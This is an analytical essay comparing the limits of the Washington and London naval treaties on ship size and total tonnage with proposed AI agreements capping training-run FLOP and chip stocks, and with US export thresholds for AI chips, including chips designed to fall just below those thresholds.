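From the signing of the Washington treaty to the end of 1936, Britain, the United States and Japan laid down only two capital ships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, but at least 68 cruisers of more than 7,000 tons. Capital ships had a limit on total tonnage throughout this period, and cruisers had none until 1930. That may not explain the difference, because capital ships also had a building holiday and governments were short of money.

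### What navies built under each combination

The table covers these three navies unless it says otherwise. Tonnages are the declared ones, except for Japan's last battleships.

| Limits in force | Class and period | Ships begun or planned | Largest new ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Capital ships, before 1922 | 26 new ships on Hughes's scrapping list | 41,200 tons, with larger ones on order |
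| Both, plus a building holiday | Capital ships, 1922-36 | 2 ships, 70,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Both, without a holiday | Carriers, 1922-36 | 11 by the United States and Japan, including 4 conversions | 33,000 tons |
| Unit limit only | Cruisers with 8-inch guns, 1922-30 | 38 ships, 365,200 tons | 10,000 tons |
| Both | Large cruisers, 1931-36 | 7 with 8-inch guns, at least 23 with smaller guns | 10,000 tons |
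| Unit limit only | British and American capital ships, from 1937 | 7 in Britain's 1936 programme alone | 35,000 tons, later 45,000 |
| Neither | Japanese battleships, from 1937 | 4 ships, of which Japan completed 2 as battleships | About 65,000 tons |

The limit on the size of each ship worked fairly well. Battleships had grown steadily for 20 years before the treaty, and Japan went straight to 65,000 tons once no treaty bound it. In between, even the countries that cheated exceeded the battleship limit by no more than about a fifth.

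It is less clear whether limiting total tonnage reduced the number of large cruisers. Before cruisers had a total limit, the three navies began 32 of 10,000 tons in just under nine years. After the London treaty added one, they began at least 30 of 8,500 tons or more in six years, most from 1934 onwards. The total limits changed the guns on large cruisers more than the number of ships.

The treaty limited the size and total tonnage of carriers but imposed no holiday on building them, and the United States and Japan kept building them until they had nearly used up their tonnage allowances. So battleship building stopped mainly because of the holiday. Under the two limits alone, the United States could have kept replacing its battleships, at about three every four years.

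Ships also changed more slowly than before. Hall finds that a capital ship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier, and that no other peacetime period of that length in the past century had seen so little change. He attributes this to fewer orders and smaller research budgets as well as to the size limits. The important advances were in aircraft, radar and submarine detection, none of which the treaties limited.

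### Fleet tonnage and spending

After the London treaty, the British navy minister gave Parliament the total tonnage of the five navies on three dates. The figures, from Hansard, cover everything from capital ships to submarines and use an older measure of tonnage than the treaty's.

| Navy | August 1914 | November 1918 | January 1930 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Empire | 2,160,000 | 2,566,000 | 1,253,000 |
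| United States | 881,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,204,000 |
| Japan | 522,000 | 661,000 | 807,000 |
| France | 746,000 | 670,000 | 496,000 |
| Italy | 354,000 | 380,000 | 311,000 |
| All five | 4,664,000 | 5,375,000 | 4,071,000 |

The five navies together shrank by about 1.3 million tons between 1918 and 1930. The British navy alone shrank by about the same amount, while growth of almost 10 per cent in the American navy and 22 per cent in the Japanese navy offset the French and Italian reductions. The treaty accounts for less than half of the British reduction, because it required Britain to give up only 591,000 tons, some of it in ships not yet built. Britain also no longer needed the huge fleet it had built to fight Germany.

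Spending is harder to compare because the available figures start from unusual years. The National Interest reports that Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of the national budget. Wartime inflation explains some of this, but the increase was still very large, and it came at a time when no limit applied to the navy's total size. US naval spending fell after the treaty to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934, according to Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy. But 1918 was a war year, so spending would have fallen a long way under any policy.

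### Why battleship building stopped

Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks*, a study of arms control, that the treaty may have been irrelevant because governments had already decided not to pay for the ships. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, similarly holds that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made.

There is good evidence that the naval powers would have cut back their building even without the treaty. From 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan for no great war for ten years. The US Congress had turned against naval spending. In 1921 the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent and the Japanese by more than 8 per cent. When Admiral Kato heard about the American invitation to the Washington conference, he said that Japan had no chance of building its eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to scrap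 the plan.

John Maurer replies to Berkowitz in the volume edited by Goldstein and Maurer. He points out that Britain had already tried twice to end the naval competition and failed. At the Paris peace conference, Lloyd George threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations unless Wilson agreed to limit the American navy. Later in 1919 he sent Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, to Washington to seek an agreement. Britain's pause in its own building had also failed, and Britain was preparing to compete again.

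Maurer's argument is stronger. All three governments wanted to save money, but none wanted to fall behind, and legislatures reverse budget cuts when a rival's new ships frighten them. The treaty let the three governments stop together. Without it, they would probably have built fewer ships than planned but many more than two.

*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) adds that Britain and Japan settled because they expected to lose a race against American industry. Austen Chamberlain, then the British finance minister, had little doubt that the United States would outbuild Britain. Arms Control Wonk (2012), however, holds that Congress would not have supported a vigorous build-up. If so, the American threat was partly a bluff. But Britain and Japan could not be sure of that, and 15 American capital ships were already under construction.

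The Depression began in late 1929, so it cannot explain the first seven years of restraint. It helped extend the building holiday in 1930, when governments were desperate for savings. Hoover requested no new ships as president, Hoffman reports, and Congress removed all money for naval construction in 1932 and 1933. The Depression began to have the opposite effect in 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt used emergency funds for economic recovery to order 32 ships.

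Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, connects the limits to the wider political settlement and criticises arms control theory for relying almost entirely on the superpowers and nuclear weapons. The limits and the settlement were connected in 1921. According to a lecture published by Kansas State University, the US Navy's General Board wanted a fleet equal to Britain's, or equal to the British and Japanese fleets combined if those two countries remained allies. On Hughes's original figures, matching both fleets would have required 800,000 tons of capital ships instead of 500,000. The Four-Power Treaty ended the alliance, which removed the case for the larger fleet.

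But naval agreements depended only partly on good relations between the powers. Britain and the United States were in no danger of war in 1927, yet they failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 wrecked the settlement in East Asia, but none of the three largest navies began a battleship for another five years. Hall concludes that the powers reached agreement only when they had no serious conflicts with each other and faced no immediate threat from outside. Hall's conclusion explains when they could sign a treaty better than how long they kept to it.

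### American building below the limits

A limit is binding if a country would have built more without it. In the simplest case:

tonnage held = the smaller of the tonnage the country wants and its limit

A navy well below its limit is therefore building all it wants, or all its government will pay for, and the limit has no effect on it. By this test, most of the limits did not bind the United States until the mid-1930s. According to a U.S. Naval Institute (1938) summary of every American shipbuilding law since the war, Congress authorised one new carrier in the Washington treaty's first decade, which brought the carrier total to 81,000 of the 135,000 tons allowed. It also authorised 23 cruisers but at first paid for only 13. Even after the emergency programme of 1933, Congress had provided for only about a third of the destroyers and submarines that the London treaty permitted.

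New budget rules caused some of this delay, independently of the treaties and the level of spending. Before 1921, one bill could both authorise a ship and fund it, and it usually passed in about four months. Under the new rules, the navy had to go through 11 steps to get permission to build, which could take years, and then ask for the money separately.

In 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised the US Navy to build up to the treaty limits in every class. The 1938 article calculates that by June 1939 the United States would have provided for only 69 per cent of the modern tonnage it was allowed, and concludes that it had taken no part in a naval race. This figure is misleading because it counts only ships below replacement age, and so treats most of the old battleships as missing, although the treaties had prevented their replacement until the end of 1936. The allowance also includes extra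 tonnage that became available when other countries used the escalator clause.

Excluding battleships and the extra tonnage, the allowance was 661,200 tons. This limit had been irrelevant in 1930, but the United States had since provided for 661,238 tons, counting ships in a bill that Congress had yet to pass. The country was slightly over its allowance in cruisers and submarines and slightly under in destroyers.

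Hall notes that the Washington conference set the limit on capital ships below the size of existing fleets, so navies had to scrap ships to comply and then stayed at the limit. The London treaty set the limits on smaller classes above what Britain and the United States had, and both countries kept their fleets in those classes at almost exactly the same size for four years.

What a country wants to build also depends partly on the treaty, which the simple test leaves out. The United States had less reason to build cruisers if Japan could not build many, so a limit on Japan could restrain the Americans even when they were far below their own limit. After the Geneva talks failed, leaving no limit on total cruiser tonnage, Congress authorised 15 more cruisers within two years. According to Hall, governments also saw little point in building up to a limit that the next conference might lower,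 and the British Treasury used each approaching conference as an argument against new ships.

Japan built up to its limits throughout the treaty period. But Hall thinks the treaties hardly restrained its navy after the first reductions in capital ships, because it evaded the limits where it could. Yet he reports that Japan timed many of the ships in its 1931 and 1934 programmes for completion in 1937, just after the treaties expired. Japan would have had no reason to wait if the limits had not restrained it. Hoffman adds that in 1930-31, when a liberal government was enforcing the London treaty and cutting spending, Japanese building programmes fell to their lowest level since the war.

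### The criticisms and the replies

Historians and strategists have drawn very different lessons from these treaties, often to suit the arms control debates of their own time. In his foreword to the Goldstein and Maurer volume, Ernest May recalls that commentators in the 1920s admired Hughes's boldness, but by the 1940s commentators saw the conference as wishful thinking. In a 1968 study, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that the interwar agreements could supply a precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument.

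Critics often argue that the limits only moved the competition to other types of ship. According to May, the political scientist Hedley Bull warned American and Soviet negotiators in 1973 that limits on battleships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Costlow makes the same point about cruisers. He cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who held that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers, and Sadao Asada, who wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

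Competition did move to cruisers, but on a much smaller scale. The 38 cruisers with 8-inch guns that the three navies began by 1930 totaled about a fifth of the capital ship tonnage they had given up. At about $10 million each, the 11 American ships cost a third of what the country had already spent on its unfinished capital ships in 1921. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, while the United States had 155,000. Hoffman blames this gap on the lack of a cruiser agreement. The 1930 treaty then stopped the gap from growing.

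The move to carriers probably helped the navies. Hoffman reports that in the 1920s the General Board ranked modernising battleships first among its requests and new carriers last. Hall thinks the battleship was already effectively obsolete, so most of the money the treaties stopped navies from spending on battleships would have been wasted. But he is judging with hindsight, and the negotiators did not plan this benefit.

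Another criticism is that arms control misleads democracies. In 1940, Harold and Margaret Sprout published the first serious history of the conference, arguing that it had encouraged illusions that the democracies were slow to give up. May lists Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) among the studies that political scientists drew on when they warned against signing limits without lasting public support and against assuming that public opinion would also restrain the other side. Costlow argues that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that might be scrapped under a later treaty, and that the British Admiralty felt unable to ask for more carriers while politicians hoped for further reductions.

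Hoffman replies that Congress was already reluctant to fund the navy before the treaty. It had rejected Wilson's 1919 building programme and cut the personnel budget below what the navy needed to man its existing ships. After the treaty, Congress provided almost no money to fortify Hawaii, although the treaty allowed this. Hall adds that the limits on smaller ships did not stop Britain or the United States from rearming in the 1930s, because they could use the escalator clause to exceed those limits once they wanted to.

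Hoffman is convincing about the 1920s. But the evidence about expectations suggests that the treaties also strengthened the reluctance to build, though nobody has measured by how much. Costlow claims both that treaties only ratify what governments have already decided and that they held back American rearmament, which are hard to reconcile. He could answer that a treaty may have little effect when governments sign it and more once circumstances change, but that would give treaties more influence than his first claim allows.

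Costlow also connects the limits to the attack on Pearl Harbor. In September 1941 a Japanese government document predicted that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and he argues that the treaty had first created this opportunity to attack. Maurer and Maurer also think Japan attacked while it still had a lead, but they put more weight on the Depression, isolationism and Roosevelt's attempts to bring Japan back to negotiation through American restraint. Their explanation fits the dates better, because no treaty had limited the number of American ships since the end of 1936. But battleships took years to build, so a country that had started late could not catch up by 1941.

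Tonnage may not be the right measure of success. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the treaty's purpose as allowing each country just enough force to defend itself, while making victory too uncertain for anyone to risk war. By that standard, a navy that builds below its allowance weakens the arrangement, a point also made in the 1938 article. The standard is reasonable, but the 5:3 ratio would not have met it perfectly even if the United States had built its full allowance. Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake because it offended Japan and still left Japan superior in its own waters.

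Hall is more positive about Britain and the United States, arguing that the treaties let Britain give up its naval supremacy gracefully and removed the possibility of war between the two countries. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the naval historian John Jordan does not think the Washington treaty was disastrous for any of its signatories.

### Why the effect of each limit is hard to separate

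Two limits, each present or absent, make four possible combinations, and the naval powers tried only three. They never set a total for a class without also limiting its ships in some way. Hughes's plan for cruisers came close, but it capped their guns at 8 inches and the conference rejected it. This matters because:

effect of a unit limit when a total exists = building under both limits − building under a total alone

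Nobody can calculate this difference, since no navy built under a total alone.

The effect of adding a limit on total tonnage to a limit on ship size is easier to study, because navies built under both arrangements. But the two comparisons give different results. Navies kept building large cruisers at about the same pace after a total tonnage limit was added in 1930, while battleship building boomed after the total limit on capital ships expired at the end of 1936. Other conditions also changed in both cases. The years after 1930 brought the Depression and then Japanese expansion, and by 1937 Germany was rearming and the building holiday had ended along with the total tonnage limit.

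The powers also chose which classes of ship to limit by total tonnage. They accepted a limit for capital ships because they wanted to stop building them, and rejected one for cruisers because Britain wanted 70 cruisers. Even under identical rules, they would probably have built more cruisers than battleships in the 1920s. Comparing the two classes therefore makes the limit on total tonnage look more effective than it was.

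The ship classes were also not independent of each other. Japan built heavy cruisers partly because it could not build battleships, so the battleship limits affected the cruiser figures that would otherwise serve as a comparison. The five navies also built in response to one another, so their building programmes are closer to one case than to five.

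## Limits on AI chip stocks and on single training runs

Several proposed AI agreements would ban training runs above a certain size, which is a unit limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, none of which limits the total chips a country may hold. As of December 2026, no agreement in force limits chips or training runs.

### Chips, training runs and their units

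An AI model does arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds. In a training run, computers repeatedly test the model on examples, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly. The first run, usually the largest, is called pre-training, and later runs that refine the model are called post-training. Using the finished model is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

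AI chips are processors designed for this arithmetic. One chip is far too slow to train an advanced model, so developers link thousands into a cluster, usually in one data centre.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the amount of work in a training run, from FLOP per second, the speed of a chip or cluster. The first is like the distance a ship sails, and the second is like its speed. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

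The usual unit for comparing AI chips is Nvidia's H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or almost 10^15, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

The conversion matters because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *Data Insights* that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, while their computing power doubled. A cap on the number of chips would not have limited the part of this growth that came from faster chips, just as a cap on the number of battleships would not have limited their size.

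### What the proposals would limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty that would cap the computing power ("compute") used to develop each AI system, rather than the total used by all systems. Countries would ban any system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21, but they could build as many smaller systems as they liked. They would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of chips, with no limit on how many they held.

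Scher and colleagues published a much more detailed agreement in November 2025, and again in conference proceedings in July 2026. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction.

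The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, as would any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it. Smaller runs would need no permission. The United States and China, as the first members of an executive council, could change these thresholds by consensus.

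The ban would cover models that companies have already built. MIRI explains that the limit of 10^24 FLOP is a little less than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24, and that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. MIRI proposes such a low limit because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would need. Better methods also reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate that MIRI thinks may be too low.

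Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for a threshold below what the parties already have, because its displacement limits forced navies to scrap dozens of capital ships. But the scrapping came from the cuts in total tonnage, and the limit on each ship's size applied only to new ships, so the treaty is not quite the right precedent for a limit on single training runs. It is a better precedent for a register of chips, for which they cite its inventories of capital ships and its rule that countries notify each other of replacements.

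Under the proposed agreement, any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Each country would have 120 days to gather these clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and two weeks' notice. Owners would keep their chips and could continue using existing AI models. Factories could also continue making chips, provided inspectors could track each one until it was installed at a declared site.

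The agreement requires chips to be tracked and gathered together, but a country could increase its stock tenfold without breaking these rules.

The nearest thing to a total limit is an optional clause that would let the executive council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. This would be meant to stop any country from accumulating enough capacity to leave the agreement and quickly build superintelligence. If chips last L years and factories make at most P a year, the stock cannot exceed P × L once the chips from before the limit have worn out. With a five-year life and 5 million H100-equivalents a year, it could not exceed 25 million. But this ceiling would apply to the whole world and would not divide the chips between countries as the 5:5:3 ratio divided tonnage.

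Koopmanschap and Barten list production caps in only one other proposal, by Al Ramiah and colleagues. All eight would track chip production, register the location of chips, or both. Four are mainly studies of how to check compliance and don't specify the limits, so their lack of a chip cap means little. The other four are fuller plans, and two of these, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would allow much larger training runs.

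| Proposal | Bans runs above | Regulates or monitors runs above | Rules on chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Countries report large concentrations |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Register, declared sites, optional cap on production |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | Not stated | Tracking and a cap on production |
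| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Register |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Tracking and a register |

Plans from 2026 have not settled on a chip total either. *The Closing Window* (2026) adopts the design of Scher and colleagues, which bans large training runs, monitors data centres and tracks chip production. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to control when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of capability.

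### What was in force in December 2026

Governments have not adopted any of these plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described international proposals of this kind as still conceptual or in early negotiation, and meetings between the American and Chinese leaders later that year did not change this. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), the leaders agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but they made no major breakthroughs.

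Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had rejected an AI industry proposal to slow development of the most advanced models, because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a verifiable limit (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

In November Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, cited in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

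Some domestic laws refer to the size of training runs. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a Californian law uses 10^26. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but models that do so come under extra rules. The United States also restricts which chips companies may sell to China, but it imposed those rules alone.

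### How much training a stock of chips allows

The amount of training that a group of chips can do is:

FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

The table assumes that each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second but averages 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chip stock in March 2026.

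| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time | Total FLOP | Equivalent in runs of 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1 year | 2 × 10^23 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | About 310 |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 1.3 × 10^27 | About 1,260 |
| 20.2 million | 1 year | 2.5 × 10^29 | About 255,000 |

On these assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, while 16 chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips, because they assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their proposed agreement gives the chip the same rating for both kinds of number, but counts every 8-bit operation towards the size of the run. Even two years would be unusually long for a training run, and MIRI thinks others might detect it.

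A cap on chips does not limit the size of a training run unless something also limits the run's length. With 100,000 chips, a developer could match Grok 4's training in about 145 days. With half as many, it would take about 290 days.

At present, technical progress discourages very long runs. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and that a developer with a fixed number of chips must choose its method at the start and finish by a set date. If the run lasts t years, waiting to start improves the method but leaves less time to use it. The result is proportional to:

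t × 3^(−t)

This is highest when t = 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months, so a longer run would produce a worse model by the same date. The calculation is rough because developers can change methods and add chips during a run. But it suggests that a cap on chips would limit run size to some extent today, even without a rule on how long runs can last.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. If those restrictions worked, a developer would have much less reason to stop a training run after 11 months, and could continue for as long as its chips lasted. A cap on chips would therefore limit run size less under their agreement than it would now, so the agreement would still need its separate limit on each run.

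The limit on each run, in turn, does not restrict the number of runs. An agreement with both limits would have two conditions, where N is the number of H100-equivalents a country may hold and R is the largest permitted run:

size of each run ≤ R

sum of all runs in a year ≤ N × 4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million

These conditions resemble those for battleships. Each ship was limited to 35,000 tons, so the United States needed at least 15 to use its 525,000 tons. If each training run were limited to 10^24 FLOP, a country with 100,000 chips would need at least 1,260 runs to use a year of their time. A navy with 15 ships of 35,000 tons had reached its limit and could build another only to replace one, but the country could do another 1,260 runs the following year with the same chips.

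### Matching the naval terms to AI

| Washington treaty | AI agreement | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total tonnage of a class | Stock of AI chips | The chips can train new models every year |
| One ship | One training run | A run uses chips only for a time |
| Limit of 35,000 tons per ship | Limit in FLOP per run | The sizes of runs do not add up to the stock |
| Standard displacement | H100-equivalent | One measures weight, the other maximum speed |

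The treaty measured ships and fleets in the same unit, so a battleship of 35,000 tons took up a fifteenth of the American total for as long as the navy kept it. But AI proposals measure chips in FLOP per second and runs in FLOP. A run occupies some chips for days or months, and then they are free for the next run. In five years, the same 100,000 chips could train about 6,300 models at the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

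A cluster is more like a ship than a training run is, because the sizes of all clusters add up to the total stock of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that some regulatory proposals use a figure of 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, which equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. If that were the maximum size, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would have to be divided among at least 202 clusters, by the same calculation that gave 15 battleships.

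Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places, so that inspectors can watch them and other countries can disable them if necessary. They do not propose limiting cluster size, because a limit would spread the chips out. A limit of 100,000 chips per cluster would not make the sites invisible, though. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them.

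A more serious difference is that anyone with a trained model's parameters can copy them almost for free, whereas a second *Nelson* required another 33,500 tons of steel, guns and machinery. The limit on training does not restrict the number of copies, but a cap on chips would restrict how many could run at once, because every copy needs chips for inference. In this respect, a cap on chips would work more like a limit on the size of a fleet.

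Countries also could not scrap AI models as reliably as they scrapped battleships. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and MIRI's *Summary* puts about 30 of them above 10^25. Developers had published the parameters of many such models for anyone to download. The agreement therefore lets people keep using them but limits further training to 10^23 FLOP per run. The Washington treaty similarly restricted improvements to the battleships that navies kept. *The Closing Window* warns that if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters.

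Like standard displacement, the H100-equivalent is an incomplete measure. It compares chips by their maximum arithmetic speed and omits their memory and the connections between them. Scher and colleagues consider these less important, although they also set a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. The omissions matter more for inference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a country that replaced its chips but kept the same number of H100-equivalents could run about 75 per cent more agents after a year.

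### How fast the stock is growing

Any cap on chips would have to start from a fast-growing stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and its *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) gives 20.2 million for the end of March. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. At the more recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, it would pass 50 million by the spring of 2027.

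The computing power that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The largest data centres have grown even faster than the stock. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and by mid-2026 the largest known site had about 700,000.

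Such fast growth makes Hughes's method of stopping at existing strength harder to apply. The Washington treaty took effect 18 months after the delegates signed it. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, it would more than quadruple in that time. A cap based on the stock at signing would then require countries to give up or switch off most of their chips when it took effect, while a cap based on the stock when the treaty took effect would reward whoever bought the most in between.

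The parties would also have to decide whose chips to count. A warship belonged to one navy, but Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers*. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A limit could apply to the country where the chips are, the company that owns them or the company that trains models on them, and each choice would give different national totals.

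Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to China, or less than 6 per cent. In 1922 Japan was allowed 315,000 tons of capital ships, 18 per cent of the five navies' combined allowance, and it eventually refused to accept that share.

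## Chips built to US export thresholds

American export rules are part of the reason China holds so few of the world's AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell China any chip above certain thresholds, and until 2026 its policy was normally to refuse it. The thresholds apply to each chip, so they are a unit limit, like the treaty's 10,000-ton limit on each cruiser.

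### The thresholds of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the rules. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, used two measures. The first was a chip's computing speed, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance under the export rule is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold was 4,800.

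The second measure was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This matters for training because thousands of chips constantly share results, and slow connections leave them idle. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either one. The Washington treaty was stricter, because a cruiser had to stay within the limits on both tonnage and guns.

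Within about a month, Nvidia announced its first conforming chip, the A800, which was an A100 with connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with connections slowed from 900 to 400. The H800's performance on AI work was still more than three times the threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report (December 2024). Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. To cope with the slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers limited how many servers each piece of data could go to and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

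By a standard estimate, the pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. This is close to the 4 × 10^14 assumed earlier for an H100, although DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. DeepSeek had to do extra engineering because of the connection limit, but it still trained an advanced model.

### Performance per area

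The bureau had reached a similar view of these chips by October 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it believed that they could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the test for connection speed, kept the performance threshold of 4,800 and added a new measure:

performance density = performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a performance of about 3,950, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, far above the permitted level.

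The revision also covered weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls into this lower tier if it has a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres got easier treatment. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) shows that the relevant threshold for these chips was 4,800.

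Nvidia again designed chips to stay within the thresholds. The H20, for data centres, was just below the lower tier on both tests. The RTX 4090 D was a slower version of a gaming card that had exceeded the 4,800 threshold. The table compares these products with the thresholds. It also includes two chips covered by a January 2026 rule. Performance and density are calculated from the chips' rated speeds and areas.

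| Rule | Measure | Threshold | Product | Product's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Connection speed, GB per second | 600 | A800 | 400 |
| October 2022 | Connection speed, GB per second | 600 | H800 | 400 |
| October 2022 | Performance | 4,800 | A800 | About 5,000 |
| October 2022 | Performance | 4,800 | H800 | About 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Performance, data-centre chips | 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 |
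| October 2023 | Density, if performance is at least 1,600 | 3.2 | H20 | 2.9 |
| October 2023 | Performance, other chips | 4,800 | RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 |
| January 2026 | Performance | 21,000 | Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 |
| January 2026 | Performance | 21,000 | AMD MI325X | About 20,900 |
| January 2026 | Memory speed, GB per second | 6,500 | Nvidia H200 | 4,800 |
| January 2026 | Memory speed, GB per second | 6,500 | AMD MI325X | 6,000 |

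The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory or the connections between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100 and left its connections at full speed. Inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better at running models than its arithmetic performance suggests.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. This halted exports. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, before the restriction took effect. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government reversed its policy three months later.

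### Buying weaker chips in quantity

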